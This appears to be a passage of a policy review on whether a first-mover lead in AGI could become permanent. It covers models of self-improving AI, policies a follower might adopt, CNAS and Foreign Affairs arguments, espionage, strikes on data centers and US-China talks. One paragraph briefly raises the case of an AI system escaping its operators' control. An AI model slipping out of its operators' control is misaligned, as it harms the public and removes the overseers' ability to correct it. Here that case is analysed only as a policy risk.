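Almost all the hundredfold gaps depend on self-improving AI, so it matters how close AI is to improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that the figure is rising.

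In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite historical data suggesting that, once AI does all AI research, the gains from better AI researchers would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace of progress could then rise tenfold within about 18 months if nothing else held it back.

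A shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two models. In one, additional AI researchers can largely make up for the shortage. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and in that case additional researchers can hardly make up for it.

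Even a dramatic acceleration would not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose the follower reaches every level of capability exactly one year after the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same one-year delay becomes a gap of about a thousandfold. But the gap shrinks again when progress slows, and if AI reaches a ceiling, the follower gets there a year later. To make its lead permanent, the leader in this example would have to do something irreversible during the year when it is far ahead. Sytsma's model measures a lead as a ratio, so it would show the thousandfold gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead measures a lead in time, which stays at one year throughout this example. In that paper's model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion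 from the leader.

How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly the follower can copy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that after AGI larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones, because they could turn more output into more AI and robot labor. A country or bloc with more than half of world output could eventually produce over 99 percent of it. Davidson's main doubt is that other countries might imitate the leader. Companies in the leading country would earn more by selling their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so much of the new technology would end up in other countries. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to stop technology from spreading.

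Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argues that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster, a follower that still needed months to copy a product would be copying something obsolete. Davidson replies that AI would speed up copying too. They largely agree that the outcome depends on whether the follower has AI nearly as good as the leader's.

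The recent record supports Davidson. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the US lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. But that record may be a poor guide to the future, because people still did most AI research then. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

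### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tests whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by adopting one of two policies when the leader's income reaches five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure, while "ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

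| Policy and type of lead | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-improving AI | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Denial, no self-improvement | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, self-improving AI | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Containment, no self-improvement | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Acting earlier helps, especially against self-improving AI. Strong denial prevents about 25 percent of those hundredfold gaps if it starts early, compared with 11.5 percent if it starts at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but this is less clear when AI does not improve itself. In those runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points. Only about 80 runs are of this kind, so the percentages are imprecise.

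Denial does poorly against self-improving AI partly because of how Sytsma defines the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations draw values of λx as high as 0.50, so it can turn a positive λx negative only in about the lowest 12 percent of the positive range. A follower that stole the leader's best model might reduce the technology gap much more.

It is also unclear whether China could carry out full-stack denial. The policy resembles American export controls, so if the United States is the leader, the follower in Sytsma's model uses a tool that in reality belongs mostly to the leader.

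### From income to power

The model assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, so better technology directly raises income. Sytsma shows that a lead can still become self-reinforcing without this assumption, but how quickly it does so would depend on how much work AI already does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves rapidly at AI research but less at other work. The technology gap could then grow extremely fast while the income gap barely changed. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

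Sytsma also assumes that AGI stays under its operators' control, and leaves out war, sabotage, alliances and most trade. The model counts theft only as part of the steady rate at which the technology gap closes, so theft can't cause a sudden loss of the lead. These omissions matter most in the runs with the largest gaps. A follower that saw its relative income falling toward a hundredth of the leader's would have years to attack, form a coalition or bargain, but the model includes none of these responses. Trade could also change the result. Other countries produce about three-quarters of world output, and Davidson points out that they could outgrow the United States by trading among themselves if they had similar AI.

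Sytsma is inconsistent about whether a decisive economic advantage is permanent. He describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the report's opening, but concludes that advantages can in principle be contested and that the outcome need not be permanent. The conclusion fits the simulations better, because strong denial usually worked when AI did not improve itself.

Sytsma says that economic dominance does not amount to coercive power, and that a country might have the resources to dominate others without choosing to. A leader with a hundred times its rival's income could much more easily afford some of the means of coercion, such as the space-based interceptors in Pimpale's plan for disarming a nuclear power. But in the median run, such an income gap takes a decade or more to appear, and the rival would keep its nuclear weapons during that time.

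## CNAS and Foreign Affairs on turning AGI into power

A country that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. Writers at CNAS and in *Foreign Affairs* disagree about how hard this would be, and therefore about whether the United States should focus on extending its lead or on using AI better.

### The case for a decisive lead

In *Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS published in April 2025, Bill Drexel argues that the United States should pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China in AI. He looks beyond military and economic competition to four areas where AI raises moral questions: the conduct of war, the power of the state over its citizens, human genetics, and catastrophic accidents. Drexel thinks these dangers call for cooperation between the two countries, but he sees little chance of it because he considers China's safety culture deficient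 and its diplomats intransigent. He favors a clear US lead because he thinks that if the two countries had nearly equal AI, competition would push both toward lower standards.

Drexel wants a lead for a different reason than Aschenbrenner. He expects a large lead to give Washington more say over how the world uses AI, partly because other countries would adopt American systems instead of Chinese ones. He does not propose disarming China or shutting down its program. It is less clear why the lead would improve China's own conduct. A country that is far behind has more reason to cut corners on safety, and some of the practices that worry Drexel do not depend on frontier AI. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, for example, did not need it to produce the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

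The history Drexel cites is also evidence against lasting superiority. He notes that the American nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union soon gave way to decades of stalemate. He adds that less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools to the battlefield, which has limited the superpowers' influence over AI in war.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, promised much more in a January 2025 memo to the president. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* says that the United States "can secure dominance for the next century." SCSP proposes several parallel "moonshots" modeled on the Manhattan Project, including a government AI cluster on a military base. To hold rivals back, it would use export controls, technology denial, and other methods that governments use against the spread of chemical and biological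 weapons. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" another country's AGI systems, but only if that country had turned them against the United States.

SCSP gives no argument for the figure of a century, and the evidence it cites points to a close contest. Private investment in AI was almost nine times higher in the United States than in China in 2023, but China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. SCSP also cites a report that a DeepSeek model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argues that the United States can afford several moonshots because AGI is "not a pure hardware game." If so, China can probably afford several too, and restricting its access to hardware would do less to stop it.

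### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) supplies the theory behind much of the opposing argument. Horowitz argues that whether a country adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how much the armed forces must reorganize to use it. Innovations that require little of either spread quickly, but when one requires a lot of both, few countries can follow, and the first to master it may stay ahead for a long time.

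Horowitz uses aircraft carriers as one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers in groups as their main striking force. The United States has had the strongest carrier fleet since the Second World War. Military leads can therefore last for generations, but the United States gained this one by making the best use of a British invention.

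The theory has mixed implications for AI. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, but running a copy is far cheaper. An army that obtained a copy would still have to change its procedures, training and chain of command to benefit from it.

*The Real AI Race*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND, centers on adoption. Their summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes five races. Four are to innovate, to integrate AI into national security organizations, to integrate it into the economy, and to supply the chips, data centers and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which it says the United States and China should avoid.

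Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in innovation but is much weaker in the other areas. Its national security agencies buy technology slowly and lack early access to the newest models. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. Kahl and Mitre argue that being first may not be decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain. Kahl returned to the subject in another *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*.

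Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are more skeptical about AGI itself in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which *Foreign Affairs* also published in 2025. They want Washington to invest in practical uses of AI instead of "dashing for something that might not exist." As evidence of the preoccupation with AGI, they cite a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee.

Their doubt about whether AGI is possible has become harder to defend. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that, according to the Washington think tank IFP, implies these companies are close to fully automating AI research. But the argument for adoption holds even if AGI is near, because a country that expects AGI soon has even more reason to prepare its armed forces and factories to use it.

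A stronger reply is that AGI might speed up its own adoption. Companies took decades to reorganize around electricity, partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills. But in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker," an AI system that can join a company much as a new employee does. He predicts that these workers will arrive before many firms finish integrating weaker models, so the economic benefits could come in a sudden jump.

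Such a system could remove some of the obstacles that Kahl and Mitre describe by drafting contracts, connecting old databases and training staff. But it could not grant itself a security clearance or the legal authority to order an attack, and it would still need factories to build drones. Easy adoption would also help China. If a stolen AGI worked as readily there as in the United States, the American lead would last only until the theft. The reply therefore supports a lasting lead only if AGI is hard to copy.

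### Which assumptions make a lead last

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman organize these disagreements in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, another *Foreign Affairs* essay. They ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman consider which policies would suit each. The table uses the same worlds to estimate how long an American lead would last.

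| AI progress and copying | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Could last if the United States gets there first and China does not stop it | Most likely to last |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Probably months | Until China decides to copy it |
| Limited progress, hard to copy | Perhaps years, but not decisive | Perhaps longer, but not decisive |
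| Limited progress, easy to copy | Brief; adoption matters most | Brief; adoption matters most |

Only the conditions in the top row could produce both a lasting lead and enough power to dominate a rival. The answers also affect one another. If superintelligence looked close and hard to copy, China would have its strongest reason to start racing. The world most favorable to the United States might therefore not last, unless an intelligence explosion was over before Beijing could react.

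The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed. SCSP names two research institutes in Beijing that openly aim to build it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, finds few "sprinters" among Chinese organizations, though DeepSeek is an important exception. The article suggests that Chinese technologists avoid promoting AGI because the Communist Party sees it as a possible threat to political stability. China could also be pursuing AGI in secret. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, government priorities and limits on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

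### The size of the US lead in late 2026

The American lead in models is small. In the summer of 2025, Kahl and Mitre put China's best models only months behind. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI still measured the gap in months, and the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls the lead "slight." AI progressed very quickly between those dates, so if American progress were already compounding faster than China could copy it, the gap should be much wider by now.

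The US lead in computing power is much larger. *Sharper* (2026), CNAS's September overview of its work on China, attributes China's deficit to export controls. Anthropic cites a forecast that Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Chinese laboratories also use Nvidia chips, so the gap in the computing power available to them is smaller. The US advantage in computing power has so far produced a lead of only months in models. One reason is distillation, which CNAS says lets Chinese developers progress faster than they otherwise could.

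Both sides can use these figures. Those who want a decisive lead can argue that because China has fewer chips, better security and stricter controls could widen the gap, especially as AI does more of the research. Those who emphasize adoption can point out that a lead of months gives the United States little time to use its better models before China has similar ones.

The chip advantage also depends on policy, which can change. President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that such sales threaten a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie want to restrict chipmaking equipment as well, to limit what China can manufacture for years.

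### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

*Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) examines how AGI would become power. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program and a former White House official. He defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than Aschenbrenner's superintelligence. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks what the United States and China could do with it. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive.

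Stokes argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." To add to a country's power, AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases it might add nothing. For example, an AGI that could manage a port as well as its staff would add little to national power if the computing cost more than their salaries.

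He proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could add to a country's power or reduce it.

AGI could make an economy richer and increase what it can manufacture. But the benefits would be greatest in a country with the factories and equipment for AGI to use, and China leads in industrial robots. In RAND's economic model, wide deployment also improves the technology. A follower that used AGI much more widely than the country that invented it might eventually take the lead.

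**Influence over information.** A country whose AI systems answered most of the world's questions could shape what people believe. But China keeps many foreign services out of its market, and other governments can choose between suppliers. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are becoming more popular as free alternatives to closed American ones. Stokes recommends offering other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and does not unnecessarily restrict their choices. That would make American AI more attractive but limit Washington's ability to use it to control those countries.

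**Military capabilities.** AGI could improve weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, but better cyberattacks would still fall far short of leaving an enemy defenseless. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that no cyberattack has ever generally disabled a country, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all its cyberweapons. It adds that AGI would have no reliable way into "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The Stuxnet malware did get into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on infected USB drives, but it wrecked only about a thousand centrifuges. A rival's nuclear forces could also still retaliate.

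**Misalignment or loss of control** could turn the lead into a disadvantage. The country with the most capable AI would probably be the first to face a system its operators could not control. Its rival would gain only if the damage stayed within the leader's borders. Drexel cites NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and eventually hit Russia as well.

Kahl and Mitre warn that mass unemployment caused by AI could destabilize the United States, whereas Beijing sees automation as an answer to its aging workforce. China faces its own political risk if AGI creates centers of power outside the Communist Party. Stokes recommends programs to soften the effects on society. A country that spent its AGI revenue on domestic stability would have less to spend on competing abroad, but if it didn't, it might be unable to compete at all.

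### When only one state has AGI

Stokes divides the future of the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

A permanent American lead would mean the world stayed in the third phase. The United States would have to prevent China from stealing its AGI, sabotaging it, or building its own. Stokes's discussion of what a country could do after losing the race suggests this would be difficult.

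Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He considers such theft justified because of China's record of taking American intellectual property, but notes that for decades US intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to collect technological secrets. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes also writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattacks, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The laggard could also bomb the leader's data centers with conventional weapons.

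China would have the same options against an American AGI, and its experience of stealing technology is more recent. Better security could make theft and sabotage harder, and the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could limit the damage. But a single successful theft could end the third phase, so the leader would have to prevent theft for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly.

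The leader would also have to stop China from building its own AGI. Sabotage or bombing could delay China's program, but China would keep its scientists and could keep copies of its models elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons program in secret. To keep a permanent monopoly, the leader would have to find and attack each new project, possibly for decades, in a country with nuclear weapons. AGI might make surveillance and sabotage much more effective, but the leader would need that improvement before China finished its own system.

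Stokes wants officials to hold an exercise in which they decide when and how Washington might act to keep China from getting AGI, but he does not recommend starting such a campaign. Possible measures range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, including preventive strikes before China succeeds. Planners would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Wilkins's headline that it is time to "consider" strikes is accurate only in the sense that Stokes wants officials to rehearse the decision.

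William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objects that attacking data centers over how China might use them would be reckless and could start a war between nuclear powers. An exercise carries much less risk than an attack, and it might persuade officials that the military options are worse than they had assumed. But Beijing could interpret serious preparations as a sign that Washington intended to strike, which would give it a reason to hide or disperse its program.

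Timing is the hardest part of any such plan. A strike in the second phase might still prevent AGI, but the intelligence would be uncertain. By the third phase, the intelligence might be better, but the target would already have AGI and might use it to defend itself or retaliate. Stokes wants the government to track the inputs to AGI, such as chips, and to identify key performance thresholds. These measures would help only if AGI had a recognizable threshold, which he doubts.

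### Talks with China

Stokes also wants diplomatic channels for discussing AGI with allies and China. He argues that rivalry and the need for some coordination will coexist, and that policymakers will have to manage that tension. He thinks prospects improved when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. In early September, before a planned visit by Xi to Washington, Stokes said the best he expected was for both sides to find the talks constructive.

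In June, Ferguson (2026) also saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Drexel had already advised Washington to be realistic about the chances of substantive progress with China, though he too supports continued diplomacy on military AI and, more discreetly, on AI safety. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a commentary arguing that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks because AI's risks cross borders.

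Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS suggest starting with measures to prevent accidents involving military AI, which would not require either side to give up innovation. IFP's more ambitious proposal is joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, along with preparations to verify that each side follows them. Either agreement would be difficult to combine with an open attempt at permanent dominance, because China would have little reason to accept limits that kept it behind.
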